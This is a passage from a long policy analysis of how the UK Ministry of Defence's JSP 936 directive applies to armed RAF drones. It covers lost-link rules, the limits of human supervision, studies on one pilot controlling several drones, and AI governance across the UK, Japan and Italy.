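A link can also fail in only one direction. A pilot who can send commands but receives no data can still cancel an attack, but lacks the current information needed to approve one. If commands stop reaching the drone while its data still arrives, the pilot might watch an airliner approach and be unable to stop the drone from firing.

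Under the Military Aviation Authority's rules, orders should include a plan for a lost link. It should cover automated recovery routes and heights, ways of keeping clear of other aircraft, the agencies to contact, and how to end the flight if necessary, which could mean crashing the drone into the sea. The rules do not specify what should happen to the drone's weapons.

JSP 936 raises the question of whether a system should "fail safe" or "fail operational". The answer differs for an aircraft's flight controls and its weapons. A jet cannot stop in mid-air, so its flight controls have to keep working after a fault. For its weapons, the safest response to a fault is normally not to fire.

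### Return, continue unarmed or continue to fight?

Returning home is closest to what the air-safety regulator has in mind. It suits training, but in war it lets an enemy send drones home by jamming them. The return flight can also be dangerous, because a drone that approaches British defences without answering its radio may look hostile. The crews of those defences therefore need to know its recovery route.

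A drone that loses contact could lock its weapons and carry on scouting, jamming or acting as a decoy, so the RAF would lose only part of the drone's usefulness. When contact returns, the pilot should give fresh permission before the drone fires, because the situation might have changed.

The third option is to continue under the authorisation people gave before the link failed. Whether that is defensible depends on what they authorised. The ministry has published no rule on this, so the conclusions below are inferences from its general policy.

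| Position when contact fails | Should permission survive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot has approved a shot at one jet | For a few seconds | A person has examined the target, but the information soon goes out of date |
| The pilot has a veto and has said nothing | No | The pilot may be trying to object |
| A commander has authorised attacks in an area for a set time | Unclear | The limits still apply, but nobody can cancel |
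| A commander has authorised the destruction of incoming missiles | Probably | The threat is immediate and a missile has nobody on board |

The veto is the clearest case, because a drone with a broken link would receive no signal whether the pilot agreed with the attack or was trying to stop it. Under a veto, the software should fire only if it has confirmed that the link is working in both directions.

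### Is control still meaningful if nobody can cancel?

A weapon can be under human control even if nobody can cancel its attack. A gun crew cannot recall a shell after firing it, but they still control where it goes. However, a drone may search for hours, much longer than the minute or two a shell takes to land.

Suppose a commander authorises attacks on radars in a valley that is currently empty, but where a civilian vehicle arrives on average once every two hours. If arrivals are random, the chance of at least one within *t* minutes is 1 − e^(−*t*/120), or about 8% after ten minutes and 63% after two hours. The commander's limits stay the same, but the belief that the valley is empty becomes much less reliable.

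In the ministry's example of a ship facing hypersonic missiles, the crew can switch the system off. A drone's commander may be hundreds of kilometres away without a working radio, so the example does not settle what a drone may do on its own.

On a cautious reading, JSP 936 allows permission to attack within an area to last only briefly after contact is lost, unless the drone can itself detect the changes that would have led a person to cancel the attack. The time limit on that permission should run from the last confirmed contact, not from take-off. Otherwise a drone that lost contact early in its mission could go on attacking for hours without supervision.

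### What the team would have to show

Under JSP 936, flight without a link is a different context of use from flight with one, so a single statement that "the pilot supervises the drone" would not cover both. The team would also have to test the drone with the link broken.

Tests should include the loss of satellite navigation, since an enemy who jams the data link may jam the navigation signals too. The drone would then have to estimate its position from its own movements. A good system might drift by about a nautical mile (1.85 kilometres) an hour, or 3.7 kilometres over two hours. To be reasonably sure of staying inside a permitted square 20 kilometres across, the drone would have to keep 3.7 kilometres from each edge, which leaves about 40% of the area.

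If the drone loses contact, equipment on board would have to do the monitoring that JSP 936 requires, checking for bad weather, degraded sensors and growing navigation errors. The drone also needs a way to lock its own weapons if it behaves in unintended ways, because an order to stop could not reach it. The regulator's guidance mentions "kill" switches as a possible safeguard for AI, but a switch that needs a radio signal would not work after contact is lost.

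Realistic evidence may be hard to get. The RAF expects that some of these aircraft may be certified only to a level that restricts all training to simulators. JSP 936 requires teams to analyse and mitigate the differences between a test environment and the real one. If crews had practised losing contact only in a simulator, the first real test of an armed drone's behaviour might come in combat.

### The case for carrying on and the case for disarming

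The RAF wants its drones to work in "disconnected and degraded environments". If every drone locked its weapons when it lost contact, an enemy could disarm the whole group with a jammer, and the Typhoon or Tempest crews relying on those drones would face enemy fighters alone. Such a rule, though meant to protect civilians, could lead to British deaths and encourage more jamming.

That is a strong argument for letting drones defend a crewed aircraft against missiles, but a weaker one for letting them hunt for targets. The jamming that cuts off the pilot may also disrupt the drone's radar and navigation, so human supervision could end just when the software is most likely to make a mistake. A lost link can also be a sign that the drone is damaged.

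The RAF can reduce the disadvantages of disarming by passing messages through other drones or using narrow radio beams that are harder to jam. A drone can also return to where it last had contact. At 250 metres a second, it would cover 60 kilometres in four minutes. It might lose a target because of the delay, but a pilot could then decide whether to send it back.

Commanders may also need to stop a drone for reasons that its sensors cannot detect. If governments agreed a ceasefire at noon, a drone that was out of contact and had permission to attack until two o'clock could still attack, because an order to stop would not reach it.

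## Can one pilot supervise several armed drones?

In 2007 a British pilot directed four uncrewed aircraft at once, although three were simulated and the fourth was an airliner with a safety crew on board. But telling drones where to go is easier than checking the targets they select, and there is much less evidence that one pilot can check targets for several drones.

Boardman and McNeish draw on earlier work that distinguishes "effective" human control, which helps a system perform well, from "meaningful" human control, which keeps it legal and ethical. A pilot who sends a drone to the right place to hit a simulated target has shown effective control, but meaningful control also depends on whether the pilot refuses to attack the wrong targets.

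### British trials

QinetiQ ran a 2007 trial funded by the Ministry of Defence. GeoConnexion's *World first as fast jet pilot directs multiple UAV* (2007) describes a system that let one pilot fly a fast jet and direct up to four other aircraft. An RAF test pilot in a Tornado controlled an airliner and, according to FlightGlobal's *RAF fighter pilot controls four strike aircraft*, three simulated drones. Together, the aircraft made a mock attack on a moving ground target. The software could aim the weapons, but New Atlas reported that the Tornado pilot kept the final decision to fire. The pilot apparently had to judge only one target while managing the four aircraft.

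In April 2024 QinetiQ announced a trial with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the Royal Navy. A crewed jet flew from Boscombe Down in Wiltshire to the Hebrides and took control of a Banshee, a small jet drone that the forces normally use for target practice. The Banshee carried out its orders at 350 knots alongside several digital copies. Jennings (2024) identified the crewed jet as a BAe 146, an airliner converted for testing, so its crew did not have to fly a fighter while managing the drones. QinetiQ reported no measurements of the crew's workload or mistakes. The trial shows that the data links and the drone's software worked, but not that a pilot could supervise several drones while flying a fighter.

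BAE's work is closer to the RAF's plans. Its 2025 simulation with QinetiQ, Project Hera, tested the "human-machine interface" among other things (BAE Systems, *Crewed and uncrewed aircraft come together for synthetic demonstration*, 2025). In June 2026, BAE showed journalists a Typhoon simulator with one large screen instead of the usual three (Jennings, *BAE Systems concepting Eurofighter control of CCAs for LTE*, 2026). Andrew Mallery-Blythe, a BAE test pilot, flew the demonstration, so his performance is weak evidence of how an average squadron pilot would do when tired. BAE says it uses its simulators to test pilot workload, but its public description includes no scores.

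### Allied trials with real fighters

The United States has gone further in the air. In a 2025 air combat exercise in Florida, the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E each controlled two XQ-58A Valkyrie drones (Hodges, 2025, *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms*). The F-16C normally has one seat and the F-15E has two, so comparing the two crews' mistakes would help the RAF, which flies mostly single-seat Typhoons.

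The Air Force Research Laboratory said the exercise reduced pilot workload and improved awareness. How reassuring that is depends on the comparison, because a pilot supervising two drones that fly themselves has less work than one who has to steer them, but probably more than a pilot with no drones.

The F-22, the first fighter due to control the new American drones, has directed one at a time:

- In October 2025 an F-22 pilot sent an MQ-20 Avenger on a mock mission over Nevada, in a flight that the drone's maker helped to fund (TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*).
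- A later flight from Edwards Air Force Base added patrols and simulated attacks on threats (The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026)).
- In October 2026 a pilot gave broad tactical orders to a YFQ-44A, and the drone's software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks (D'Urso (2026), in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*).

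In Europe, an M-346 jet trainer has controlled a Turkish Kizilelma drone in flight, according to *Leonardo, Baykar tout in-flight control of Kizilelma drone* (Kington, 2026). Leonardo makes the M-346 and is Italy's main company in GCAP.

These flights involved one or two real drones per pilot, whereas Streeting has spoken of five per Typhoon. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’* cites an American think tank's suggestion of six or seven per fighter. It also quotes an American general, Kunkel, as saying that fairly simple software had cut the workload enough for pilots to use larger numbers effectively. Kunkel may be right about flying and positioning the drones, but this is an official's judgement, and it does not show how many requests to fire a pilot can check.

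### What happens as the numbers rise

Researchers call the number of drones one person can control the "fan-out". According to *FleetScape* (2026), they estimate it from activity time, which is roughly how long a drone can work usefully on one instruction, and interaction time, which is how long the person needs to give the next one. In the simplest version, fan-out is activity time divided by interaction time.

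If a drone can work for 100 seconds on an instruction that takes 20 seconds to give, one person can keep five drones busy. A pilot who spends half their time flying a Typhoon needs 40 seconds for each instruction, so the number falls to two and a half.

The formula also assumes that the drones need attention at different times, which is unlikely in an air battle. If four drones request permission to fire at the same moment and the pilot takes 20 seconds to check each request, the last drone gets an answer after 80 seconds. That is too late if the drone has to fire or turn away within 60 seconds, even if the formula gives a fan-out of five.

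Experiments with experienced operators show that performance can decline even when one person controls only a few drones. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* tested eight military drone operators with four to eight years' experience. It compared a team of three people controlling three drones with one person controlling three drones using a software toolkit. The task included reporting vehicles as they entered and left an area.

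| Measure | Three people, three drones | One person, three drones |
|---|---|---|
| Missed vehicles leaving | 1% | 3% |
| Missed vehicles entering | 1% | 3% |
| Missed suspect vehicles | 0% | 0.5% |
| Reported the same vehicle more than once | 25% | 8% |
| Time for the mission to stabilise | 13 minutes | 3.5 minutes |

The lone operator did well, considering that the other arrangement used three people. But the lone operator still missed three times as many vehicles entering and leaving, even without having to fly a fighter at the same time.

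In another study, *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*, operators on the ground found three drones fairly manageable but had more trouble with more than six. The paper attributes this mainly to interactions between the drones, which it describes as growing "exponentially". If drones interact only in pairs, the number of interactions grows more slowly than that but still steeply, from three pairs with three drones to 15 with six.

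Sadler and Brandt, who presented research on multi-drone control for NASA, cited earlier findings that controlling several drones considerably increases workload and reduces awareness. They also cited 2007 work in which Cummings and colleagues reported that the number of drones a person can handle depends largely on the level of automation and the demands of the task.

The number of drones can also change during a mission. For *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of four to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their mental workload.

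Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy, but accuracy fell when the number rose by eight or more. After a small decrease, participants tended to report at least as much workload as those who had watched the smaller number throughout. Several described relief when the number dropped, but some of the mental effort lingered. A pilot who has just lost a drone may therefore still feel some of the strain of watching the larger group. The participants were members of the public working online, and software could easily report a missing drone, so the experiment is better evidence about human attention than about air combat.

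### Wrong advice and too little time

The pilot has to watch the drones and also notice when the software has chosen the wrong target. Older experiments show why such errors are hard to notice.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave 80 students a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Students with the aid showed what psychologists call automation bias: they missed events that it failed to point out and did worse at monitoring than students without it, and some followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other instruments that were always right.

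Decision aids can mislead real pilots too. In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had 27 pilots fly 20 simulated approaches during which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine pilots had no decision aid, nine had a display that showed where the ice was, and nine had one that showed what action to take. Accurate information helped both groups with displays. When the information was wrong, both did worse than the pilots with no aid, and the pilots who had been shown what action to take did especially badly.

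The prompt "hostile: approve shot?" is close to a command. Showing the pilot the jet's speed, height, course and failure to answer an identification request leaves more of the judgement to the pilot. The icing experiment suggests that showing the data would be safer when the software is wrong, although the pilot would probably take longer to read it.

More drones make this problem worse because they leave less time for each decision. Suppose a proper check takes 30 seconds and accepting the software's recommendation takes two. The Tempest pilot with 25 seconds per jet can't finish a check, so he or she can only trust the software or refuse to fire. The pilot might choose conscientiously and still have no way of catching the error.

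PsyPost's *study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes an experiment that the RAF could adapt to measure this. Thirteen experienced fighter pilots, some retired, flew six scenarios in a realistic cockpit simulator. Four scenarios included a drone that made errors, and in the other two every drone was reliable. The researchers were studying trust, but a British version could have the faulty drone recommend an airliner as a target, and could vary how long the pilot had to respond.

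### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

The drone operators' results support sharing the work with another person, since the team of three missed fewer vehicles. But the team also took almost four times as long to settle into the mission and made more duplicate reports of the same vehicle. With armed drones, that kind of confusion could lead two people to approve shots at the same jet while nobody deals with another. A controller on the ground should therefore have clearly assigned drones or targets before the fight begins, because neither person would have time to divide up four requests as they arrive.

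A second person in the cockpit avoids the problem of a broken radio link, but does not always improve performance. *Always in (partner) action?* found that working in pairs might improve simulated flying, but only when people were in a suitable mental state for the task.

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, tested a vest that vibrates on the side a danger is coming from. Eighteen students and staff at Cranfield University monitored a simulated car or drone while up to three other vehicles converged on it. These started about 50 metres away and moved at 15 metres a second, so they arrived in roughly three seconds. People felt less aware and had a higher workload when monitoring the drone, where danger could also come from above or below. The vest improved their ratings of their own awareness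 without increasing workload.

It did so even when the researchers switched the screens off, which is a reason for caution. People who can't see anything may feel well informed when they aren't, and Wang and colleagues cite evidence that this type of rating is closely tied to confidence. *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response To Understand Situational Awareness* tested pilots controlling several drones more objectively, by checking whether they looked in the right place when asked to find one.

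Vibration could alert a Typhoon pilot to a drone on the left that needs attention, but could not show whether the drone's target is an airliner. Ranking alerts by risk would make sense, so that a request to fire near an air route appears before a report of low fuel. The vest experiment did not test ranking. Software might also hold back minor messages when the pilot is busy. *Mental Workload Estimation Based on Physiological Features for Pilot-UAV Teaming Applications* explored how to detect when a pilot is busy, using body signals recorded while people flew a simulator and answered requests from drones.

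Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with an automated adviser. Those who experienced some of its rare failures during training later checked its advice more thoroughly. The training reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it, and it can't help a pilot who has no time to check a machine's advice.

Reducing the number of drones is the simplest remedy, but the RAF would lose some of the extra aircraft it wants. The ground operators in the one-to-many study coped better when they could manage drones in teams instead of one by one. Managing drones in teams suits orders such as "search this area", but it is much less suitable for approving attacks, because one approval for a whole team could cover both a hostile jet and an airliner.

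### What JSP 936 requires

The Ministry of Defence covers all of these remedies to some extent in JSP 936, but not with equal force.

| Remedy | Closest duty in JSP 936 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Another crew member or controller | Identify and plan the number and location of staff | Should |
| Better alerts and displays | Work out what users need, set acceptance criteria and involve users in testing | Must |
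| Practice with machine errors | Train people on unusual cases that force them to fall back on other ways of working | "Essential" |
| Fewer drones or decisions per person | Analyse how people and AI divide the work in every mode | Must |

The ministry defines only "must" and "should", not "essential", so a project team could argue that "essential" training on machine errors is not strictly compulsory. The analysis of training needs is only a "should", even though it is meant to consider how far users ought to trust the system.

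The design duties are stronger. Users must take part in testing when the system is new and again after engineers retrain its AI. If an update made the drone better at recognising fighters but changed how it displayed uncertain identifications, pilots would need to test the update before it entered service. Teams must also follow the ministry's human factors process, JSP 912, which the ministry notes does not specifically address AI. A team could therefore follow JSP 912 without ever testing whether pilots notice a wrong recommendation presented with high confidence.

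### Is there a safe number of drones per pilot?

None of these studies supports a fixed safe ratio of drones to pilots. Hunt and colleagues point out that the limit varies too much with the task, the controls and the drones' behaviour for a universal number to be practical. For example, supervising three surveillance drones is much less work than supervising three drones that request permission to fire missiles.

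Simulators are still the best place to look for a limit, because researchers cannot safely use a real airliner to test whether a pilot would shoot it down. But a pilot in a simulator is not afraid of dying, and the simulated enemy's deception may be much weaker than a real enemy's. Errors are also far more common in experiments than they should be in service. Pilots will watch for errors if they meet a faulty drone in four flights out of six, but they may stop watching after 500 correct recommendations.

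The samples are small as well. If the RAF repeated the experiment with 13 fighter pilots and included one wrong target in four of each pilot's six flights, there would be 52 wrong targets. Even if the pilots refused all of them, the true rate of missed errors could be almost 6%. To show that it was below 1%, the RAF would need about 300 wrong targets without a miss, ideally spread across many pilots.

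Limiting the number of attack decisions a pilot faces at once would be more useful than limiting the number of drones the pilot supervises. A Typhoon pilot might reasonably oversee five drones that are searching, jamming or flying home, if only one at a time can send a request to fire. When several targets appear together, the other drones would have to turn away or send their requests to a controller who has time to check them. This rule would make the RAF miss some chances to fire, and simulator tests could show how many.

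## Do the rules bind Japan, Italy and foreign suppliers?

JSP 936 binds the Ministry of Defence's own staff, but not the Japanese and Italian governments, which are designing Tempest with Britain, or an American company that might sell Britain a drone. Britain can decide only which foreign AI its own forces may use and which British AI it will provide to others. Paragraphs 109 to 114 of the directive cover both decisions and are much stricter about the AI Britain receives than about the AI it provides.

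### Foreign AI coming in, British AI going out

Before British forces use AI that another country developed, the Responsible AI Senior Officer must be satisfied that it meets the 2022 policy statement. The same duty covers foreign data and foreign models that Britain trains further. The officer can delegate the check to local staff, but a "Statement of AI Ethics Assurance" is still required. The ministry doesn't specify whether the supplier, the partner government or the British team has to provide it.

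When Britain shares or exports its own AI, the officer who approves the transfer "should" be satisfied, "as far as possible", that its use would be in line with British policy. This is good practice, not a compulsory rule. Suppose Britain gives Japan software that recognises air-defence radars, for a drone that needs a pilot's approval before it fires. Two years later, Japan puts the same software in a missile that attacks without anyone's approval. The British officer would have broken no compulsory rule by approving the transfer without checking for this possibility.

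The duty is weaker because Britain has no authority over Japanese forces, and a country that has paid for part of an aircraft is unlikely to accept a British veto over how it fights. But Britain decides whether to share the software, so the ministry could have made the check compulsory while accepting that nobody can guarantee the result. Export licensing is a separate safeguard, but it mainly covers unlawful use and would not necessarily stop a lawful use with less human supervision than Britain would allow.

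The ministry promises to "always" apply British law and ethics to AI it uses abroad. Where reasonably practicable, the AI should also be compatible with the law and ethics of the country where British forces use it. If RAF drones defended Italian airspace and Italy required human approval for every shot, the RAF should normally comply, even if British policy would allow an area permission.

The ministry says the details of how allied AI will work together, ethically and technically, are "a live discussion". It supports a NATO board that is developing a certification standard for responsible AI. A NATO certificate could save British engineers from repeating some of the tests on Italian software. Japan is not a NATO member, so its software might need a separate arrangement.

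### One mission system, three countries

Tempest's mission system will combine sensor data, manage weapons and probably direct drones. In a hypothetical division of work, Japanese engineers write the part that identifies aircraft, Italian engineers the part that merges radar and infrared data, and British engineers the part that assigns drones to targets. The Japanese and Italian parts would have to pass the British check for use on the RAF's aircraft. On the Japanese and Italian aircraft, only the recommendation ("should") would apply to the British part.

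British officials might therefore have to reject a component that Japan had already accepted for its own fleet. Rejecting it once the aircraft was flying would be very expensive, so Britain needs to get its requirements into the design before anyone writes the code.

The partners could build one system with different national settings. The British version might allow a two-minute area permission, while another country's version required approval for each shot. This would work if each country controlled its own settings. Separate settings would not resolve disagreements about the shared software, such as how many airliners to include in the identification software's training data. If Japan had that software retrained on aircraft common in its region, Britain would need to retest the software's existing abilities before accepting the update.

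Secrecy could also be an obstacle. JSP 936 requires a model to have at least the same security classification as the data used to develop it. If Britain trained a model on secret recordings of Russian radars, it would have to classify the model at least as highly as the recordings, even if the recordings stayed in Britain.

### Where Japan agrees and differs

The Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* (2025) bars lethal autonomous weapons that operate "completely without human involvement" and projects that cannot comply with the law. It requires the concept for a weapon to allow for "an appropriate level of human judgment" within a responsible chain of command. "Appropriate" is about as vague as the British "context-appropriate".

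A year earlier, the Japanese foreign ministry's *Working paper submitted by Japan to the United Nations on emerging technologies* (2024) had accepted that "meaningful" involvement may vary with the weapon and the situation. It called for limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation. Britain treats such limits as a form of human control. A drone permitted to attack for ten minutes inside a marked area is therefore a borderline case under both countries' policies.

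The Japanese paper describes the weapons under discussion as those that, once an operator has switched them on, can find, choose and attack targets with lethal force by themselves. Japan took this description from the 2023 draft articles that Britain co-sponsored. British ministers later declined to adopt almost the same definition from the Lords committee. That refusal is compatible with co-sponsoring the articles, which used the description to set the subject of the talks, not to ban everything it covered. But the articles do show that Britain can work with a definition if it chooses to.

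The two countries differ more in how they check a project. Japan classifies AI by whether its output affects a destructive function. If it does not, the project team mainly assesses its own work. Otherwise the project needs a legal and policy review before it starts, and the ministry cancels any project that fails. A project that passes counts as high risk and goes through technical reviews at milestones, such as before design approval and before testing.

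Britain instead classifies AI by the risk left after safeguards. In automatic mode, the missile-launcher software described earlier would be high risk in Japan however good its safeguards were. A British team could rate it as moderate risk and get approval from its own organisation. On this point, a team that is too optimistic about its safeguards would find the Japanese system harder to get around.

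In other ways the Japanese guideline is weaker. It covers only research and development, whereas JSP 936 applies until a system leaves service. Japanese officials decide case by case how to treat projects that were already under way in June 2025. GCAP began in 2022, so Japan may not put Tempest through the full process. The Japan Times reported two further problems: ministry officials screen the ministry's own research, and the screening depends on how much data companies disclose.

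Japan is under the same pressure as Britain to speed up. Adnkronos' *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use* (2026) reports that the ministry calls for maximum use of AI with human involvement. An official warns that if Japanese forces cannot keep up, they will have difficulty working with American forces.

### Where Italy agrees and differs

Italy's language in Geneva is even closer to Britain's. In March 2026 its delegation said it "fully supports" the idea of "context-appropriate human judgment and control" (Permanent Mission of Italy to the Conference on Disarmament, *Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, 2026). "Control" sounds stronger than Britain's "involvement", but JSP 936 requires that involvement to achieve meaningful human control, so the practical difference may be small. Italy also agrees with Britain that existing humanitarian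 law fully applies to new weapons.

Italy has been more willing to define the weapons. The Permanent Mission of Italy to the Conference on Disarmament (2025) described a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention. It took this to imply the use of AI at all three stages. Under that definition, a flying bomb that uses a simple fixed rule to home in on any radar signal might not count, although it would fit the Japanese description.

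The three partners disagree most clearly about new law. Italy supports banning weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law and regulating the others. Unlike Britain and Japan, it also joined Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) in favour of negotiations. If Italy joined a binding protocol and its partners did not, Italian Tempests would have to meet rules that did not apply to the British and Japanese fleets. The partners might find it cheaper to build every aircraft to the Italian standard.

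| | Britain | Japan | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's role | Context-appropriate involvement that achieves meaningful control | An appropriate level of judgment within a responsible chain of command | Context-appropriate judgment and control |
| Weapons it opposes | Those without such involvement | Those that cannot comply with the law, and lethal ones with no human involvement at all | Those that cannot comply with the law |
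| International rules it wants | Norms based on existing law | "Effective rules", not necessarily binding ones (2024) | Prohibitions and regulations, with negotiations |

Italy's entries are diplomatic positions, so they do not show what an Italian project team has to do before it can put AI in a weapon.

### Is there a common rule for GCAP?

The nearest thing to a text shared by Britain, Japan and Italy, which all belong to the convention, is the set of elements that the Geneva expert group adopted by consensus in September 2026. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), the elements call for responsible human command, limits on targets, time and area, and the ability to stop or disable a weapon where feasible. They do not cover a weapon if the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and the timing.

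The elements would therefore cover a drone that chooses its own targets inside a kill box, but not a Tempest pilot who picks each target and the moment to fire. The three countries have at least agreed what kinds of limit such a drone needs. But the elements are not binding, and they do not settle whether a pilot, a ground controller or a commander should give permission to fire.

The British and Japanese directives do not settle that for GCAP either, because each is a national document. The partner governments could agree a common rule or write one into the aircraft's requirements. The rule would have to cover what happens when a pilot from one country takes charge of another country's armed drone.

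### A British pilot and an allied drone

Suppose an RAF pilot in a Tempest loses two drones, and an Italian commander offers two Italian ones already in the air. If the pilot orders them to attack, Britain is arguably using foreign AI, so a British officer should already have checked it. Nobody can do that in the middle of a battle, so the RAF would need to prepare a list in peacetime of the allied drones its pilots may direct and the tasks they may give them. A drone that Britain had checked only for scouting could scout for the pilot but not fire.

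Two sets of rules would then apply, and the pilot could do only what both allowed. If the Italian drone required approval for every shot, it would reject a British area permission. If the drone accepted hour-long permissions but British rules did not allow them, the pilot would still have to withhold them.

The pilot also has to understand what a drone's confidence score means. The score of 0.94 in the North Sea example was accurate, but scores can be too high. If the Italian drones were wrong 15 times in 100 at the same score, the chance that four independent identifications were all correct would fall from about 78% to 52%. The pilot could not see this on the display, so the countries need to test their drones' scores against the same set of targets.

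Handing over a drone in flight can also leave a pilot with a permission to attack that someone else gave under different rules. If an Italian pilot has authorised attacks in an area for ten minutes and a British pilot takes over after four, six minutes of the Italian pilot's permission remain. The safest design would cancel the permission at the handover and require a new one from the British pilot before any further attack.

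### An American drone that Britain cannot fully inspect

Britain may buy Storm Fighter from an American company, and even a British supplier could have American partners. TWZ reports that BAE is working on such drones with Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works and also supplies the system that manages the flight of Boeing's Ghost Bat. The maker's nationality therefore does not reliably show who wrote each part of the software.

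If the American company let the ministry test the drone but refused to show it the targeting model or the training data, the ministry would still need as much confidence in that AI as in AI made for it. The origin of all training and test data must also be assured and documented. Before an existing model is reused, the person who owns the risk must have appropriate access to information about the model's assumptions, known errors and weaknesses.

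The contract terms that would let teams meet their compulsory duties are only recommended. The ministry says contracts "should consider" access to data and algorithms, and that teams should check whether foreign export controls would restrict Britain's freedom to maintain, modify, upgrade and operate the AI. A team could sign a contract without that access and later find that it cannot meet the duties.

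The ministry can make up for some of the missing information by testing the system from the outside. Suppose it needs about 3,000 error-free trials, as the launcher team did, and the company issues four updates a year without explaining the changes. The ministry might then have to repeat every trial after each update, for a total of 12,000 a year. Access to the model would help engineers decide which tests to repeat, though they would still need to run some.

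Britain could also put its own software between the American targeting system and the missile. This simple program would block any shot outside the permitted area, after the permitted time or without valid human approval, and British engineers could inspect every line of it. But it could not detect whether the American software had mistaken an airliner for a fighter. If the remaining uncertainty was too great, the ministry would have to refuse the AI, whatever it had already spent on the aircraft.

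### Would closer ties with America help?

In September 2026 Britain and the United States began work on an AI and autonomy partnership. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (2026), the ministry's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce will work with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to deliver "trusted, interoperable capabilities" faster. The office also announced that a British undersea drone had fired a torpedo developed by the United States and Australia. The firing shows that allies can put one country's weapon on another's drone, but not that they can inspect each other's targeting software.

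The partnership could still make assurance easier. The same Pentagon office publishes a toolkit for checking AI, which Japan's Ministry of Defense uses as a worked example in its guideline. The toolkit includes model cards, which the British handbook also uses. If the three countries recorded their tests in compatible forms, British officials could reuse some American and Japanese evidence. But they would need permission to see it, and the announcement does not guarantee them access to companies' models or data.

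Critics worry that Britain will become too dependent on American technology. Cole and Wilkinson report "kill switch" anxieties in Westminster, where some policymakers regard the United States as an untrustworthy ally. They expect this dependence to continue and want mandatory testing and more openness about how the armed forces use AI. Tinline (2026), in *UK's armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch*, is more optimistic that Britain can develop its own advanced technology without giving up the alliance.

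A kill switch in this sense is a way for a foreign government or company to disable British equipment, not a safety control for the RAF. Dependence on foreign suppliers could also delay repairs. If the RAF grounded its drones after a wrong attack, it might have to wait for an American company to find the fault and for American officials to approve the export of the repaired software. An adversary might also break into any channel that let the supplier disable or update the drones remotely. JSP 936 requires a security analysis and recommends that it include the supply chain.

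Buying British would reduce some of these risks, but BAE could also withhold data or build on other companies' software. Some of the foreign material also comes from outside the United States. In August 2026 Britain gained access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where, as Cole and Wilkinson explain, it can train military AI on battlefield data. This data could make a drone much better at recognising Russian vehicles. Under JSP 936, the ministry would still have to establish where the data came from and whether it met British policy, and engineers would have to check that a model trained on Ukrainian data worked where the RAF meant to use it.

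## Is the ministry following its own policy?

Nobody has published proof that the Ministry of Defence has broken its own policy on AI in weapons. This is only mildly reassuring, because most of the records that would reveal a breach, such as risk ratings, legal reviews and approval decisions, are secret. Storm Fighter is not yet in service, so its use cannot be checked against the policy. But outsiders can check whether the ministry has set up the safeguards it promised, and whether the targeting network it is now building fits the policy.

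### The officers' first report

The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), published eleven months after JSP 936 became public, describes how the ministry's organisations were applying the policy. It lists 17 that had nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer, including the RAF and Sheffield Forgemasters, a steelmaker the ministry owns. Each officer submits a yearly statement on whether the organisation follows the policy, with auditable evidence. More than half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and a minority said they were not using AI yet.

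The ministry says it has made the appointments that JSP 936 requires. It described the wider effort as "at a formative stage", with gaps still to close in skills, data management and governance.

The officers have less power than their title suggests. The ministry calls the role "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical". The officers do not test or certify systems, and are not responsible for the deployment of those systems. Local managers handle most risks and pass only the more serious ones upwards.

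That is a reasonable way to run an organisation as large as the RAF, where one person could not check every piece of software. But JSP 936 also asks these officers to make some specific judgements, such as whether foreign AI meets British policy before British forces use it. An officer who has to judge an American drone's targeting software will depend on other people's technical advice. In 2025 some officers got that advice from experts who supported them alongside their main jobs. In their statements, the officers stressed the value of dedicated teams.

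The ministry concluded from the statements that "the level of governance matches the level of AI activity". This is weak evidence, because the organisations assessed themselves. The ministry also limited the report to how mature its organisations were and called it a "high-level overview". It can show that the RAF has a process for checking AI, but not whether a particular targeting system passed the checks or whether it should have.

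Part 2 of JSP 936 is still not public, which breaks no rule. But without it, an outsider could not check whether a project's team had scored its risk correctly, even if the rating leaked.

### What happened to the ethics panel?

The AI Ethics Advisory Panel was the ministry's main source of outside criticism on this subject. The Ministry of Defence says the panel may advise on, scrutinise and challenge the "full span" of principles, policies and frameworks for ethical AI. The panel has no decision-making power, and it had no part in the 2022 policy on autonomous weapons.

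The Ministry of Defence (2020) gave the panel modest terms of reference. It would formally meet no more than once a quarter, and members would spend about two hours a quarter on meetings. Members could not reveal what the panel discussed beyond what the ministry chose to make public.

In the early discussions, though, one member objected that Britain's position was cautious, not world-leading, according to partly redacted papers obtained by Drone Wars UK (2023). The notes also contain a call for rules that meet Britain's legal and ethical obligations but "do not impede our ability to fight effectively". Drone Wars UK asked whether the ministry would put those obligations or the ability to fight first if they conflicted.

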